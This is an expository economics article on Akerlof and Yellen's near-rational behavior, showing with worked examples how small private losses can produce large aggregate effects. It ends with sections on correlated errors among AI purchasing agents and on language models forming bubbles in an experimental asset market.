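# Akerlof and Yellen on near-rational behavior: small private losses, large aggregate effects

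## Why a small mistake costs its maker little and can still move a market

Near-rational behavior leaves an agent only slightly worse off than the best available choice would. The economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen, both then at the University of California, Berkeley, developed the idea in two papers of 1985. *A Near-Rational Model of the Business Cycle, with Wage and Price Inertia*, in the Quarterly Journal of Economics, concerns firms that leave prices and wages unchanged after a change in the money supply. *Can Small Deviations from Rationality Make Significant Differences to Economic Equilibria?*, in the American Economic Review, concerns the general problem. Akerlof and Yellen concluded that many people or firms can each miss their best choice slightly, losing almost nothing themselves, and still noticeably change market-wide prices, output or employment.

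Both papers were part of a dispute about recessions. Standard macroeconomics in the 1960s added a fixed money wage to a model in which firms maximize profit and households maximize utility. This "sticky" wage explained why employment falls when demand falls. In the 1970s the New Classical economists rejected sticky wages. Akerlof recounted in his Nobel lecture, *Behavioral Macroeconomics and Macroeconomic Behavior* (2001), that they insisted every decision about prices, wages, hiring and saving be consistent with maximization. In their models, a change in the money supply that everyone foresees moves all prices and wages in proportion and leaves output unchanged.

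Keynesians relied on sticky wages and prices to explain economic fluctuations. Jones and Stock (1987), in *Demand Disturbances and Aggregate Fluctuations*, summarized the objection that this theory required people to pass up trades they could see would benefit both parties. The New Classical alternative, in which rational people misread the information they have, had not yet conclusively explained the business cycle.

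The underlying New Classical objection was that a firm with the wrong price loses profit, so it has no apparent reason to keep that price. Akerlof and Yellen calculated how much profit it loses.

The benchmark is expected-utility maximization, which means choosing the option with the highest probability-weighted average of a fixed utility function. For a firm that cares only about profit and faces no uncertainty, this means choosing the most profitable action. Jones and Stock, using Akerlof and Yellen's definition, call an agent's response to an economic shock of size ε near-rational if the agent's loss, compared with the best it could have achieved individually, is second-order in ε. A second-order effect shrinks with the square of the shock, while a first-order effect shrinks in proportion to it. Akerlof gives the example of a 5% shock, where ε is 0.05 and its square is only 0.0025.

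An agent's private loss is measured individually, taking everyone else's behavior as given, so it leaves out the effects of other people's mistakes on that agent.

### The envelope theorem

Suppose an agent chooses a number x, such as a price, and receives a payoff f(x, a), where a stands for circumstances outside the agent's control, such as demand. At the best choice x* the slope of the payoff in x, written f′, is zero. A Taylor expansion around x* gives

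f(x, a) ≈ f(x*, a) + f′ · (x − x*) + ½ f″ · (x − x*)²

The middle term drops out because f′ is zero at x*. Since x* is a maximum, f″ is negative, and the loss from choosing x instead of x* is about ½|f″|(x − x*)². Halving the mistake therefore cuts the loss to about a quarter.

Suppose a now changes by ε and the agent does nothing. The best choice moves by roughly kε, where k measures how strongly it responds to circumstances. The agent's choice is therefore off by roughly kε, which lowers the payoff by about ½|f″|k²ε² relative to the best choice. The new circumstances may well shift the agent's payoff by a first-order amount, but an agent who adjusts perfectly sees the same first-order shift, because a small change in one's own choice has no first-order effect on a smooth objective at its optimum. This result is the envelope theorem.

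The argument requires a firm's profit to vary smoothly with its price. A farmer who asks 1% above the market price for wheat identical to everybody else's sells nothing, and that loss is not second-order. Akerlof and Yellen therefore give the price-setting firms in their business-cycle model some monopoly power, so that a slightly wrong price loses them only some of their customers.

The same result can hold without monopoly power if firms choose quantities rather than prices. Jones and Stock studied competitive markets in which some firms hire as many workers as they need to meet demand, without comparing the wage to what the last worker adds to revenue. Such a firm loses about half the price of output times the curvature of its production function times the square of its hiring error. Total employment and output still change to first order.

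### A monopolist who charges 49 instead of 50

A monopolist with no costs faces the demand curve q = 100 − p. Its profit, p(100 − p), is highest at a price of 50. In the table, buyers' surplus is the most buyers were willing to pay minus what they do pay, and total surplus is buyers' surplus plus the monopolist's profit.

| Price | Output | Profit | Buyers' surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
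| 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 1,250 | 3,750 |
| 49 | 51 | 2,499 | 1,300.5 | 3,799.5 |
| 51 | 49 | 2,499 | 1,200.5 | 3,699.5 |
| 45 | 55 | 2,475 | 1,512.5 | 3,987.5 |

If the monopolist charges 49 instead of the profit-maximizing 50, it loses 1 out of 2,500 in profit, or 0.04%. Output rises by 2% and total surplus by about 1.3%. At a price of 45, the mistake is five times as large and the lost profit is twenty-five times as large, but the gain in total surplus is a little less than five times as large.

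At a price of 50 − d, profit is 2,500 − d² and total surplus is 3,750 + 50d − d²/2. The coefficient on d is the gap between the price of 50 and the cost of making one more unit, which is zero here. Cutting the price by 1 sells one extra unit, which is worth about 50 to its buyer and costs nothing to produce, so total surplus rises by about 50. The monopolist takes in 49 for the extra unit but loses 1 on each of the 50 units it would have sold anyway, so its profit falls by 1.

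In *Small Menu Costs and Large Business Cycles*, Mankiw (1985) made a closely related calculation for a monopolist that sets its price in advance and must pay a small "menu cost", such as printing a new catalog, to change it. Demand then falls by 1%, which leaves the old price too high. If a 1% price rise would reduce the firm's sales by about 10%, the social gain from correcting the price is 23 times the firm's own gain. If it would reduce sales by about 2%, the ratio is over 200. Mankiw's firm is fully rational, because it keeps the old price only when changing it would cost more than it brings in. Someone who saw only the prices would have trouble telling it apart from a near-rational firm, and the arithmetic is much the same for both.

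### Mistakes in an exchange economy

The American Economic Review paper extends the argument well beyond a single seller. Jones and Stock describe it as giving a wide range of microeconomic examples in which actions that cause the individual almost no loss bring large losses or gains to society. One example is an exchange economy, where people trade goods they already own and nobody produces anything. When a fraction of the agents fail to maximize, equilibrium prices shift to first order, even though those agents' own losses are only second-order.

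Mistakes move the price because they change demand by their full amount. Suppose a fraction β of people each demand ε more of a good than is best for them at the current price. Average demand rises by βε, and the price has to rise until demand falls by the same amount. If average demand falls by s for each unit increase in price, the price rises by about βε/s, which is proportional to ε rather than ε². The mistakes have to be in the same direction. If half of these people wanted ε too much and the other half ε too little, their errors would cancel and the price would not change.

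An invented apple market makes the sizes visible. Everyone wants 10 − p apples at price p. Half the people own 8 apples each and the other half own none, so the average is 4 and the market clears at a price of 6. Now let half of each group consume 0.2 apples more than is best for them. Average demand rises by 0.1, and the price goes to 6.1. Measured in money:

- each person who makes the mistake loses 0.02 by it, compared with choosing best at the new price;
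- a buyer who makes no mistake ends up 0.395 worse off than before, because apples cost more;
- an owner who makes no mistake ends up 0.405 better off, for the same reason;
- averaged over the whole population, the loss is 0.005 per person.

Halving the mistake halves the price change and roughly halves what buyers lose and owners gain. The average loss falls to a quarter.

Buyers' losses and owners' gains nearly cancel because every unit bought is also sold by someone. When the price rises, someone who buys z units on balance pays an extra z times the increase, and someone who sells z units on balance receives that much more. People also adjust how much they trade, but by the envelope theorem that adjustment has no first-order effect on their own welfare. The first-order gains and losses therefore sum to zero across the market, although individual buyers and sellers still lose or gain to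 first order. The sum counts a dollar the same whoever holds it, so anyone who gives more weight to apple buyers than to apple owners will find a first-order change in welfare.

Each buyer who makes the mistake is 0.415 worse off than before, but choosing perfectly would reduce that loss by only 0.02. The rest of the loss comes from the price, which no single buyer can change. These buyers therefore have little private incentive to correct the error, even though the shared error hurts them.

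In the apple market, the people who do maximize absorb the extra demand by eating 0.1 fewer apples each, but they do so only because the price has risen, so they don't undo the mistake's effect on the market. Maximizers may even make that effect larger. The intuition behind *Small Deviations from Maximizing Behavior in a Simple Dynamic Model* is that non-maximizers give everyone else a reason to take advantage of them, and where trading is easy enough, this can turn seemingly small deviations into sizeable market effects.

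*Irrationality-Proofness* (2013) shows that if even one consumer or firm chooses irrationally, a competitive equilibrium need not be Pareto efficient, meaning that some other arrangement could make one person better off and nobody worse off. This is consistent with the cancellation, because the loss of 0.005 per person is an inefficiency, but only a second-order one.

Lamba makes a more basic objection in *Implausible Equilibrium Solutions in Economics and Finance*, which is that Akerlof and Yellen's 1985 analysis compares one equilibrium with another and so rules out the possibility that non-maximizing agents keep the market from settling at all. The apple market example has the same limitation, since it gives the new price but does not show how the market reaches it.

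### What a distortion adds

Total welfare changes only to second order in the exchange economy, but the monopolist's 1.3% comes from a distortion, a gap between what one more unit is worth to a buyer and what it costs to produce. Monopoly creates such a gap, and so does a sales tax. To first order, the change in total surplus is the gap multiplied by the change in quantity, added up over all goods. Where there is no gap, a first-order change in quantity has no first-order effect on total surplus.

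Suppose the price on the earlier demand curve starts at the cost of production, zero, so output is 100 and total surplus is 5,000. Raising the price to 1 cuts output by one unit. Buyers lose 99.5, the seller gains 99, and total surplus falls by 0.5. If the price instead starts at the monopoly level of 50 and rises to 51, output also falls by one unit, but total surplus falls by 50.5, about a hundred times as much.

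Akerlof and Yellen's American Economic Review paper has two cases with distortions, one of which combines monopoly with technical change. With the same demand curve and a unit cost of 2, the monopolist's best price is 51. If a new technique cuts the unit cost to zero, the best price falls to 50. A monopolist who stays at 51 out of habit loses 1 in profit, while society loses 50.5 in surplus.

The other case is a shock to the money supply. Blanchard and Kiyotaki (1985), in *Monopolistic Competition, Aggregate Demand Externalities and Real Effects of Nominal Money*, explain why market power matters there too. When each firm already charges its most profitable price, none gains by cutting its price alone. But if all prices and wages fell together, the money people hold would buy more, and demand would rise for every firm's product. Every firm would profit from the extra sales because its price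 exceeds the cost of making one more unit. Firms unintentionally cause much the same increase in demand when they leave their prices unchanged while the money supply grows.

The first-order effect can be a gain or a loss. When the money supply falls and prices don't, people's money buys less than it would have if prices had fallen too, and output drops further below its best level. Ball and Romer (1987), in *Are Prices Too Sticky?*, pointed out that these first-order gains and losses average to zero over good and bad shocks. The monopolist's table shows the same pattern. Charging 1 too little adds 49.5 to total surplus and charging 1 too much removes 50.5, an average loss of only 0.5. The distinction between first-order and second-order effects is therefore not enough to show that economic fluctuations are harmful on average.

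To settle that question, Ball and Romer had to compare private and social losses that are both second-order. In their model, the social loss from rigid prices always exceeds the private loss, and in principle by any multiple, but for parameter values they considered plausible it was only 1.4 times as large. The ratio falls toward one as competition among sellers intensifies, because the gap between price and cost closes and a firm gains less from other firms' flexibility.

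## Firms that leave prices and wages unchanged after a change in the money supply

In Akerlof and Yellen's business-cycle model, many firms each sell a slightly different product. A firm that charges p sells

X = (p/p̄)^(−η) · (M/p̄)

where p̄ is the average price and M is the money supply. The elasticity η, which is greater than one, is roughly the percentage of its sales a firm loses by raising its price 1% above everyone else's. The ratio M/p̄ is what people's money will buy, and it sets total demand. A firm with N workers who each supply effort e produces X = (eN)^α. Since α is between zero and one, each extra worker adds less output than the one before.

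Effort depends on the real wage, which is the money wage w divided by p̄. Under this efficiency-wage assumption, better-paid workers work harder, perhaps because they have more to lose if fired. A firm gets effort most cheaply at the real wage where 1% more pay brings exactly 1% more effort. That wage can be high enough that some people who want jobs can't find them, and firms still have no reason to cut it. In a boom, firms can therefore hire more workers without raising the real wage.

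Suppose every firm starts at its most profitable price and wage, and the money supply then rises by a small fraction ε. A fraction β of firms follow a rule of thumb and change neither. The rest are maximizers, who reset both. If Π is profit, the gap between the two kinds of firm is

G(ε) = Π(pₘ, wₘ; p̄, M) − Π(p₀, w₀; p̄, M)

where the subscript m marks a maximizer's new choices and 0 marks the old ones. Both firms face the same p̄ and M, so at ε = 0 the effects of those two variables cancel. The rest of the derivative is the slope of profit in the firm's own price times the change in pₘ, plus the same product for the wage. Both slopes are zero because the old price and wage were the best available. So G′(0) = 0, as the envelope theorem implies.

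### How much employment changes

A maximizer charges a fixed markup over the cost of making one more unit. That cost rises in proportion to p̄, because the firm keeps its real wage constant, and it rises by (1−α)/α percent for each 1% increase in the firm's own output. Let θ be the percentage by which maximizers raise their prices when money rises by 1%. The average price then rises by (1−β)θ, and a maximizer's price ends up βθ above the average. The pricing rule becomes

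θ = (1−β)θ + ((1−α)/α) · [1 − (1−β)θ − ηβθ]

The bracket is the change in the maximizer's sales: the gain from higher demand minus the customers it loses to cheaper rivals. Solving for θ gives

θ = ((1−α)/α) / [β(η/α − η + 1) + (1−β)(1−α)/α]

Average output rises by 1 − (1−β)θ, and each 1% of extra output takes 1/α percent more labor. The rule-of-thumb firms also need extra workers for another reason. Prices have risen and their money wage hasn't, so their real wage and their workers' effort both fall by (1−β)θ. The percentage change in employment for each 1% change in money is therefore

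(1/α)(1 − (1−β)θ) + β(1−β)θ

If β is zero, θ equals 1 and this elasticity is zero, which is the New Classical result. The elasticity is positive for any positive β, so employment changes to first order while the profit gap changes only to second order.

With α = 0.5, η = 3 and β = 0.5, θ is 0.4 and the elasticity is 1.7. A 2.9% rise in money then raises employment by 5%. The formulas give these results for other values of β:

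| Share of rule-of-thumb firms (β) | θ | Employment elasticity | Rise in money that raises employment 5% | Profit a rule-of-thumb firm loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 1.25 | 4.0% | 0.30% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 1.70 | 2.9% | 0.08% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 2.5% | 0.02% |

In the last row there are no maximizers, so θ describes what a single firm would do if it started maximizing.

When half the firms follow the rule of thumb, employment responds 85% as much as when all of them do. Maximizing firms limit their price increases because a full increase would send customers to the firms that haven't raised prices, a case of strategic complementarity. For the same 5% rise in employment, a rule-of-thumb firm loses less when more firms follow the rule.

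Akerlof and Yellen's own table puts the profit loss at 0.080% for the middle case. For a 10% rise in employment it is 0.306%, close to the fourfold increase that a second-order loss predicts. The size of the loss is easy to check. If a firm's price is wrong by a fraction d, it loses about Kd² of its profit, where

K = ½(η−1)(η/α − η + 1) / (1 − α(η−1)/η)

Here K is 6. Maximizers raise their prices by about 1.15%, so a firm that leaves its price unchanged loses about 6 × 0.0115², or 0.08%. Its wage error adds almost nothing to this loss.

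The largest loss in the table is 5.05%, with a demand elasticity of 100 and β = 0.25. The formula gives nearly the same figure when α is 0.75 and employment rises by 10%. K is then about 6,600, but the price error is under 0.3%, because maximizers raise their prices very little when competition is this strong. Even so, a firm would probably notice a 5% loss.

### Competitive markets

That worst case holds only if the price error is tiny. With η = 100 and α = 0.5, a firm that charges 1% too little gets 2.7 times as many orders as it would at the right price, and if it fills them all, its costs exceed its revenue. Under perfect competition, profit has no derivative at the market price, so the second-order argument fails for pricing mistakes like the wheat farmer's.

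The competitive firms that Jones and Stock studied make their mistake in hiring instead. When demand rises, firms that follow a rule of thumb hire more workers, which pushes up the real wage and leads profit-maximizing firms to cut jobs. Total employment still rises by about 1/k percent for each 1% of extra demand, where k is the ratio of labor's marginal product to its average product. The model confirms Akerlof and Yellen's conjecture that their result can hold without monopoly power or efficiency wages.

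Suppose maximizing firms and rule-of-thumb firms are equally large, output is the square root of labor, and a 1% higher real wage increases labor supply by 0.2%, the middle of three values that Jones and Stock consider plausible. If demand rises by 0.25%, the real wage has to rise by about 3%. Maximizing firms cut employment by 6%, rule-of-thumb firms raise it by 7%, and total employment grows by 0.6%. The rule-of-thumb firms lose 0.4% of their profit. That loss is five times as large as in Akerlof and Yellen's middle case, while the employment gain is about an eighth as large.

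They also can't meet a rise in demand much above half of 1% at any wage, because most of the workers they add come from maximizing firms, where they were producing more. Jones and Stock point out that their model has such a ceiling when labor supply is inelastic. In that case, hiring mistakes in a competitive market get expensive very quickly.

### Whether private losses stay small

The same difficulty appears with monopoly power. Ball and Romer (1987), in *Real Rigidities and the Non-Neutrality of Money*, calculated what a producer loses by ignoring a 5% change in the money supply when nobody else adjusts either, so that output also changes by 5%. Their base case has prices 15% above the cost of one more unit and a labor supply elasticity of 0.15. The results depend almost entirely on the labor market:

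| Labor market | Private loss, as a share of revenue | Social loss divided by private loss |
|---|---|---|
| Producers do their own work | 0.7% | 1.2 |
| Producers hire at a wage that clears the market | 38% | 0.02 |
| Efficiency wages; real wage rises 0.1% per 1% of output | under 0.01% | 33 |
| Efficiency wages; real wage rises 0.5% per 1% of output | about 0.2% | 1.4 |

The 38% figure results from a large fall in the real wage. With a labor supply elasticity of 0.15, a 5% fall in output cuts the market-clearing real wage by about a third. Any single firm could then profit greatly by cutting its price and hiring at the lower wage, so few firms would leave their prices unchanged out of habit.

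Akerlof and Yellen's maximizers never change their real wage when demand changes, a more extreme assumption than the one in the third row. The tiny losses in their table therefore result as much from efficiency wages as from the second-order argument. Ball and Romer observe that Akerlof and Yellen introduced efficiency wages so that monetary shocks would change involuntary unemployment, and did not examine how much the size of the effect depended on them.

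The result therefore depends heavily on how real wages behave over the business cycle. Ball and Romer chose 0.1 because many studies find that real wages hardly vary with the cycle. Jones and Stock relied on a study by Mark Bils, who followed individual workers and found that average real wages rise by 1.5 to 2% when the unemployment rate falls by one percentage point. That is compatible with 0.1 only if output rises by at least 15% at the same time, which is implausible. If Bils is right, the last row of the table is closer to the truth, and the social loss is not much larger than the private one. Ball and Romer also concede that they assumed, rather than derived, how real wages behave under efficiency wages.

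### Which firms adjust

A firm like the one in *Small Menu Costs and Large Business Cycles* pays a small cost to change its price. If that cost is a share z of its profit, the firm keeps its price unchanged as long as Kd², the share of profit it loses from a price error of d, is less than z. It therefore tolerates errors below √(z/K), or about 1.15% when K = 6 and the cost is 0.08% of profit.

The definition of near-rational behavior restricts how a firm's loss shrinks as shocks get smaller, but does not specify the largest loss the firm will accept. Ball and Romer think it plausible that people lose considerably more through imperfect rationality than a new price tag would cost.

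The two kinds of firm should also respond to different remedies. Telling a near-rational firm the right price could make it better off. A firm with a menu cost already knows the right price and needs a cheaper way to change its old one.

In Akerlof and Yellen's model, the share of firms that follow the rule of thumb, β, is fixed and does not depend on how far a firm's price is from its best price. Every firm starts at its best price, so all the rule-of-thumb firms make the same small error. Caplin and Spulber (1987), in *Menu Costs and the Neutrality of Money*, object that such reasoning strictly applies only to the first monetary shock in an economy's history, because after that some firms' prices are already wrong.

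The loss from leaving a price unchanged is second-order only for a firm that starts at its optimum. With K = 6, a firm at its best price loses 0.06% of its profit by ignoring a 1% shock. A firm whose price is already 5% too low loses about 1.5%, and ignoring a 1% shock that widens the gap raises its loss to about 2.2%, an increase eleven times as large as the first firm's loss. For a firm that is already off by d, the extra loss from ignoring a shock of size ε is about 2Kdε, which is first-order in ε.

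In Caplin and Spulber's model, each firm lets inflation erode its relative price until it reaches a lower limit, then raises it to an upper limit. Suppose the limits are 10% apart and relative prices are spread evenly between them. When the money supply grows by 1%, the tenth of firms nearest the lower limit reach it and raise their prices by 10%. The average price rises by 1% and output doesn't change, even though nine in ten firms leave their prices unchanged. This result holds only if relative prices are evenly spread and the money supply never falls or jumps.

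Golosov and Lucas (2007), in *Menu Costs and Phillips Curves*, tested the idea in a more realistic model. They used US consumer prices from 1988 to 1997, when inflation was about 2.5% a year. Sellers changed 22% of prices each month, and the average increase was 9.5%. Inflation that low can't explain increases that large, so Golosov and Lucas also gave each firm its own productivity shocks. The model fits these data when changing prices costs firms about 0.5% of revenue, close to the 0.7% that an earlier study estimated for supermarkets.

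They then raised the money supply once by 1.25%. Output rose a little and returned to normal by the middle of the first quarter. When they instead chose at random which firms could reprice, keeping the average frequency of price changes the same, output rose much more and took longer to return to normal. With realistic monetary shocks, the menu-cost model produced less than a tenth of the observed fluctuations in output.

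A near-rational economy could resemble either version. If habit keeps firms from adjusting no matter how wrong their prices are, the random version describes the economy better, and small mistakes have large effects. If firms overlook small errors but correct big ones, the effects mostly disappear. Golosov and Lucas acknowledge that Virgiliu Midrigan found more small price changes in Chicago supermarket data than their model allows. Firms making those changes were probably already close to their best price, so something between the two versions fits the data better.

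### Large shocks and high inflation

If losses are quadratic, firms should be much less willing to ignore a large shock than a small one. Under steady inflation at rate g, a firm that changes its price every T years, with errors centered on zero, loses an average of Kg²T²/12 a year from wrong prices and pays z/T a year to change them. The total is lowest when T³ = 6z/(Kg²), so the frequency of price changes rises in proportion to g^(2/3). Eight times the inflation means four times as many price changes. A model in which a fixed share of firms never adjusts would not predict this relationship.

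Golosov and Lucas compared their model with studies of price changes in Israel, Poland, Mexico and the euro area. Firms changed prices more often where inflation was higher. The model matched most of these cases, although Golosov and Lucas had fitted it only to low-inflation American data. A version with no firm-specific shocks, which is the case the two-thirds rule describes, matched the data only at the very highest inflation rates, because at low inflation firms still change many prices in response to such shocks.

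Firms also repriced more often as inflation climbed in 2021 and 2022. In recent menu-cost models with this feature, doubling a monetary shock less than doubles its effect on output, because the larger shock prompts more firms to change their prices. Akerlof and Yellen's fixed β is therefore a reasonable approximation only for modest shocks.

Akerlof, Perry and Dickens (2000), in *Near Rational Wage and Price Setting and the Long Run Phillips Curve*, let the share of near-rational firms depend on inflation. When inflation is low, a firm loses little by giving it less than full weight in setting wages and prices, and many firms do so. Wages then lag somewhat, and employment can stay higher while inflation stays low but positive. As inflation rises, ignoring it becomes more expensive, so firms start to take full account of it and the gain in employment fades. In this account, the lowest sustainable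 unemployment rate comes with a little inflation, and both zero inflation and high inflation leave more people out of work. This differs from the view, held by many economists since the 1970s, that unemployment returns to a single "natural" rate whatever the inflation rate.

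## Mistakes that many investors or AI agents share

Akerlof and Yellen's rule-of-thumb firms all make the same error, so their errors add up, while opposite errors in the apple market would cancel. Between these extremes, the total effect depends on how strongly people's errors are correlated. Suppose N people each make an error that is zero on average and has standard deviation σ, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. The average error then has standard deviation

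σ · √(ρ + (1−ρ)/N)

If a million people make uncorrelated errors, their average error is about a thousandth of a typical individual error. If the correlation between their errors is only 0.01, the average error is about a tenth of a typical individual error, and adding more people barely reduces it.

### Small errors in share prices

Hassan and Mertens (2011), in *The Social Cost of Near-Rational Investment*, study how correlated errors affect the stock market. They credit the idea of near-rationality to Akerlof and Yellen's 1985 work and to Mankiw. In their model, households decide how much to invest in shares before they know how productive capital will be. Each household sees the share price and a private signal, which is future productivity plus random noise. Its forecast contains a small error, partly its own and partly shared by all households. The shared part, ε, makes households slightly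 too optimistic at some times and slightly too pessimistic at others.

Suppose ε happens to be positive:

1. The average household is a little too optimistic and wants more shares, so the price rises. The errors peculiar to single households cancel.
2. Other households see the higher price. It might be due to ε, or to good news that other people have received, so they raise their own forecasts somewhat.
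3. They buy more shares, the price rises again, and forecasts rise with it.
4. Households know that prices contain this noise, so they give the price less weight. Less of what they collectively know then reaches the price.

If a household gives weight α₁ to its own signal and α₂ to the average forecast, which it can work out from the price, the average forecast of productivity η is

(α₀ + α₁η + ε) / (1 − α₂)

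When α₂ is 0.9, the market multiplies the common error by ten. If nobody made errors, the price would combine all the private signals and reveal productivity exactly.

Hassan and Mertens's formulas show how quickly that breaks down. Suppose private signals are so noisy that 100 households would have to pool theirs to halve their uncertainty about productivity, measured by its variance:

| Common error, as a share of productivity's standard deviation | Amplification of the error | Uncertainty that remains |
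|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0% |
| 0.1% | 400 times | 20% |
| 1% | 47 times | 68% |
| 10% | 2 times | 98% |

Amplification shrinks further down the table because households stop relying on the price. In the 1% row, a household that stopped making its own error while everyone else kept making theirs would lower its mean squared forecast error only from 69% to 68% of the original uncertainty, because it would have no better information than its neighbors, who already allow for the noise. If everyone stopped making the error, the uncertainty would disappear.

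Ball and Romer objected that first-order gains and losses from rigid prices average out over good and bad shocks. That doesn't happen here, because excessive optimism and excessive pessimism both make the price less informative.

To estimate the size of the harm, Hassan and Mertens fitted a larger model to US economic data and to professional forecasters' predictions. A household in this model would give up 5.31% of its consumption forever to have all other households stop making near-rational errors, but only 0.13% to stop making its own. The error that households share about long-run productivity is 0.09% of the standard deviation of the productivity shock, and the market amplifies it 537 times. For short-run productivity, the figures are 0.42% and 99 times. About half the information in private signals never reaches share prices.

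Hassan and Mertens capped the private cost at 0.13% of consumption, a figure they took from 17 studies of how people spend when they know in advance that their income will change. On average, those studies found that people behaved rationally when mistakes would cost them more than about that much. Lowering the cap to 0.01% hardly changes the social cost, which is then 5.1%. Without a cap, the private cost rises to 0.71%, and the social cost is only about eight times the private cost.

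The 5.31% social cost also depends heavily on the assumption that households dislike waiting to learn their future consumption, even if they could do nothing with the information. Without that assumption, the social cost is 1.06%. The model also doesn't let households buy more information. Noisy prices might make research more rewarding, which would reduce the social cost somewhat.

### When other people's mistakes change the best choice

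In Hassan and Mertens's model, errors spread because people learn from prices. Errors can also spread because one person's action changes what is best for another. Fehr and Tyran (2005), in *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes*, distinguish between strategic complementarity, where an agent who does more of something gives others a reason to do more of it, and strategic substitutability, where others have a reason to do less.

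Suppose everyone's best choice changes by b for each unit change in the average choice. A share β of people choose ε too much, and the rest respond optimally. The average then changes by

βε / (1 − (1−β)b)

If one person in five makes the mistake, the results are:

| b | Change in the average choice | Distance of those who err from their own best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (complementarity) | 0.56ε | 0.56ε |
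| 0 | 0.20ε | 1.00ε |
| −0.8 (substitutability) | 0.12ε | 1.10ε |

Under complementarity, the mistake moves the average four to five times as far as it does under substitutability. If losses are quadratic, the people who make the mistake also lose only about a quarter as much, because everyone else has moved toward them. Fehr and Tyran argue that complementarity will therefore lead to more mistakes as well as larger effects, provided people correct costly mistakes.

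They illustrate this with an experiment they published in 2001, whose price-setting game drew on the models of Akerlof and Yellen and of Blanchard and Kiyotaki. Groups of four people played firms, each choosing a price from 1 to 30 in every period. If the other three raised their prices, a player generally earned more by doing the same. After 20 periods, the experimenters openly cut the money supply by two-thirds, which lowered the equilibrium average price from 18 to 6. For half of the players, the equilibrium price fell from 27 to 9 and the payoff in money from 600 to 200, but the payoff's purchasing power stayed at 40.

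Some groups saw their possible payoffs in money and others saw them in purchasing power. The best reply to any average price was the same in both versions, and players could find it by looking for the highest number in a column. With payoffs in purchasing power, prices reached the new equilibrium fairly quickly. With payoffs in money, they took much longer, although Fehr and Tyran had designed the game so that few players would confuse money with purchasing power. A player who expected others to be confused, and so to keep their prices high, had good reason to keep a high price too. The confusion delayed the adjustment, but each version of the game had only one equilibrium.

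### A long-run prediction that survives mistakes

Some predictions don't depend on how rational people are. In *Equilibrium Analysis in the Behavioral Neoclassical Growth Model*, Acemoglu and Jensen (2018) consider a change that raises total saving at current wages and interest rates, such as a cut in the tax on capital income. Capital then accumulates, wages rise and the return on capital falls. Some households may respond by saving less, perhaps because of a bias. Acemoglu and Jensen prove that these responses cannot leave the economy with less capital per worker than it started with.

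Those households cut their saving because capital had risen, so they would have no reason to cut it if capital ended up below its original level. To show this geometrically, let M(k) be the capital that households choose to hold when wages and returns correspond to capital k. M(k) is above k when capital is very scarce and below k when it is very plentiful. If a policy lifts M(k) above k at the old steady state, M(k) must equal k again at some higher k.

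The proof covers rules of thumb, persistently wrong beliefs and preferences that change as a planned date approaches. It does require that:

- the economy produces a single good, which people consume or invest;
- a household with more assets never chooses to hold less next period;
- random events affect individual households but not the totals;
- the way people form beliefs eventually settles down;
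- there is only one steady state. If there are several, related results hold for the highest and the lowest.

Hassan and Mertens's economy violates the third condition because households share an error that varies from one period to the next, which makes total saving random. The condition can hold if errors are independent across households or if the bias never changes.

The theorem also concerns only the direction of the long-run change. Capital could rise by 1% where rational households would have raised it by 10%. A bias can even reverse the prediction if it changes the initial response. If enough savers are biased, a tax cut meant to encourage saving may reduce it, and capital then falls. In discussing near-rational behavior, Acemoglu and Jensen refer to Herbert Simon and later writers on random choice. Like Akerlof and Yellen, they ask which individual mistakes matter in equilibrium.

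### AI agents that buy on people's behalf

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, ask the same question about software that chooses and buys goods for people, without citing either 1985 paper. Such an agent may misjudge what its owner wants and, at given prices, buy a slightly wrong basket of goods. If these errors also shift total demand, prices no longer reflect what people want. Hadfield and Koh argue that prices stay undistorted if each buyer has little effect on them and the agents' errors are independent with zero mean.

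Copies of one model can easily make correlated errors. They have the same trained parameters, so a product description that misleads one copy will probably mislead many others. Different instructions and random variation in the model's output make their choices differ, but only the errors caused by these differences cancel out. In the apple market described earlier, suppose a million buyers' agents each typically misjudge demand by 0.2 apples. If the errors are independent, the price typically moves by 0.0002. If their correlation is 0.25, it typically moves by 0.1, and doubling the number of buyers barely reduces that.

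The same copying can undermine the assumption that buyers are small. A million shoppers whose agents all respond alike will affect prices much as one very large buyer would. The errors would also have a nonzero mean if a seller learned to manipulate the model or if the model favored certain marketplaces.

Hadfield and Koh also apply the point to firms. They cite as a precedent the Flash Crash of 2010, which erased about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Automated trading probably made it worse. But shared errors don't always harm buyers. In a model Hadfield and Koh describe, AI agents' mistakes change demand in a way that leads sellers to cut prices, and consumers gain more from the lower prices than they lose from the mistakes.

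### Language models in an asset market

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 language models in a simulated market that Cars Hommes and colleagues had earlier used with human participants. Six agents forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods, and their forecasts determine the price:

price today = (average forecast of tomorrow's price + 3) / 1.05

The asset pays an average dividend of 3 and the interest rate is 5%, so its fundamental value is 60. Agents know both numbers but not the formula. An agent earns up to 1,300 per period for an accurate forecast. The reward falls with the square of the error and reaches zero when the forecast is off by 7.

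Strategic complementarity is very strong in this market. Suppose one agent always forecasts 70 and the other five learn to forecast the price correctly. The price settles at about 67.7 instead of 60, so one agent in six moves it by 77% of its own error. The agent that forecasts 70 still earns about 89% of the maximum reward, but it would have earned nothing if the price had stayed at 60.

Saxena and colleagues first filled each market with six copies of the same model. They defined a bubble as a price that stayed above 300 for at least three periods. Four models, o3, o3-mini, OLMO-Think and Qwen3-14B, produced a bubble in every run, and Qwen3-32B produced one in 40% of runs. Human groups had produced bubbles in five of six markets. Seven models formed no bubbles but mostly made biased forecasts. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-3-Flash kept the price at or very near 60.

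More reasoning did not always make a market calmer. Qwen3-14B formed no bubbles when Saxena and colleagues switched its reasoning off. With reasoning on, it could extrapolate a rising price more aggressively but did not settle on the fundamental value.

Using different models didn't make the errors independent either. About half of the 50 runs with six different models produced bubbles, although only two of the six models produced bubbles on their own. The error in the average forecast, which all six agents in effect shared, accounted for 41% of their mean squared error. Some markets stayed calm for 25 periods before a bubble began.

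To see how a more successful agent affects the others, Saxena and colleagues placed one different model among five Qwen3-14B agents:

| Sixth agent | Its mean reward | Mean reward of the five others | Periods for the bubble to reach its peak | Periods for the price to halve afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | – | – | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 535.5 | 387.9 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
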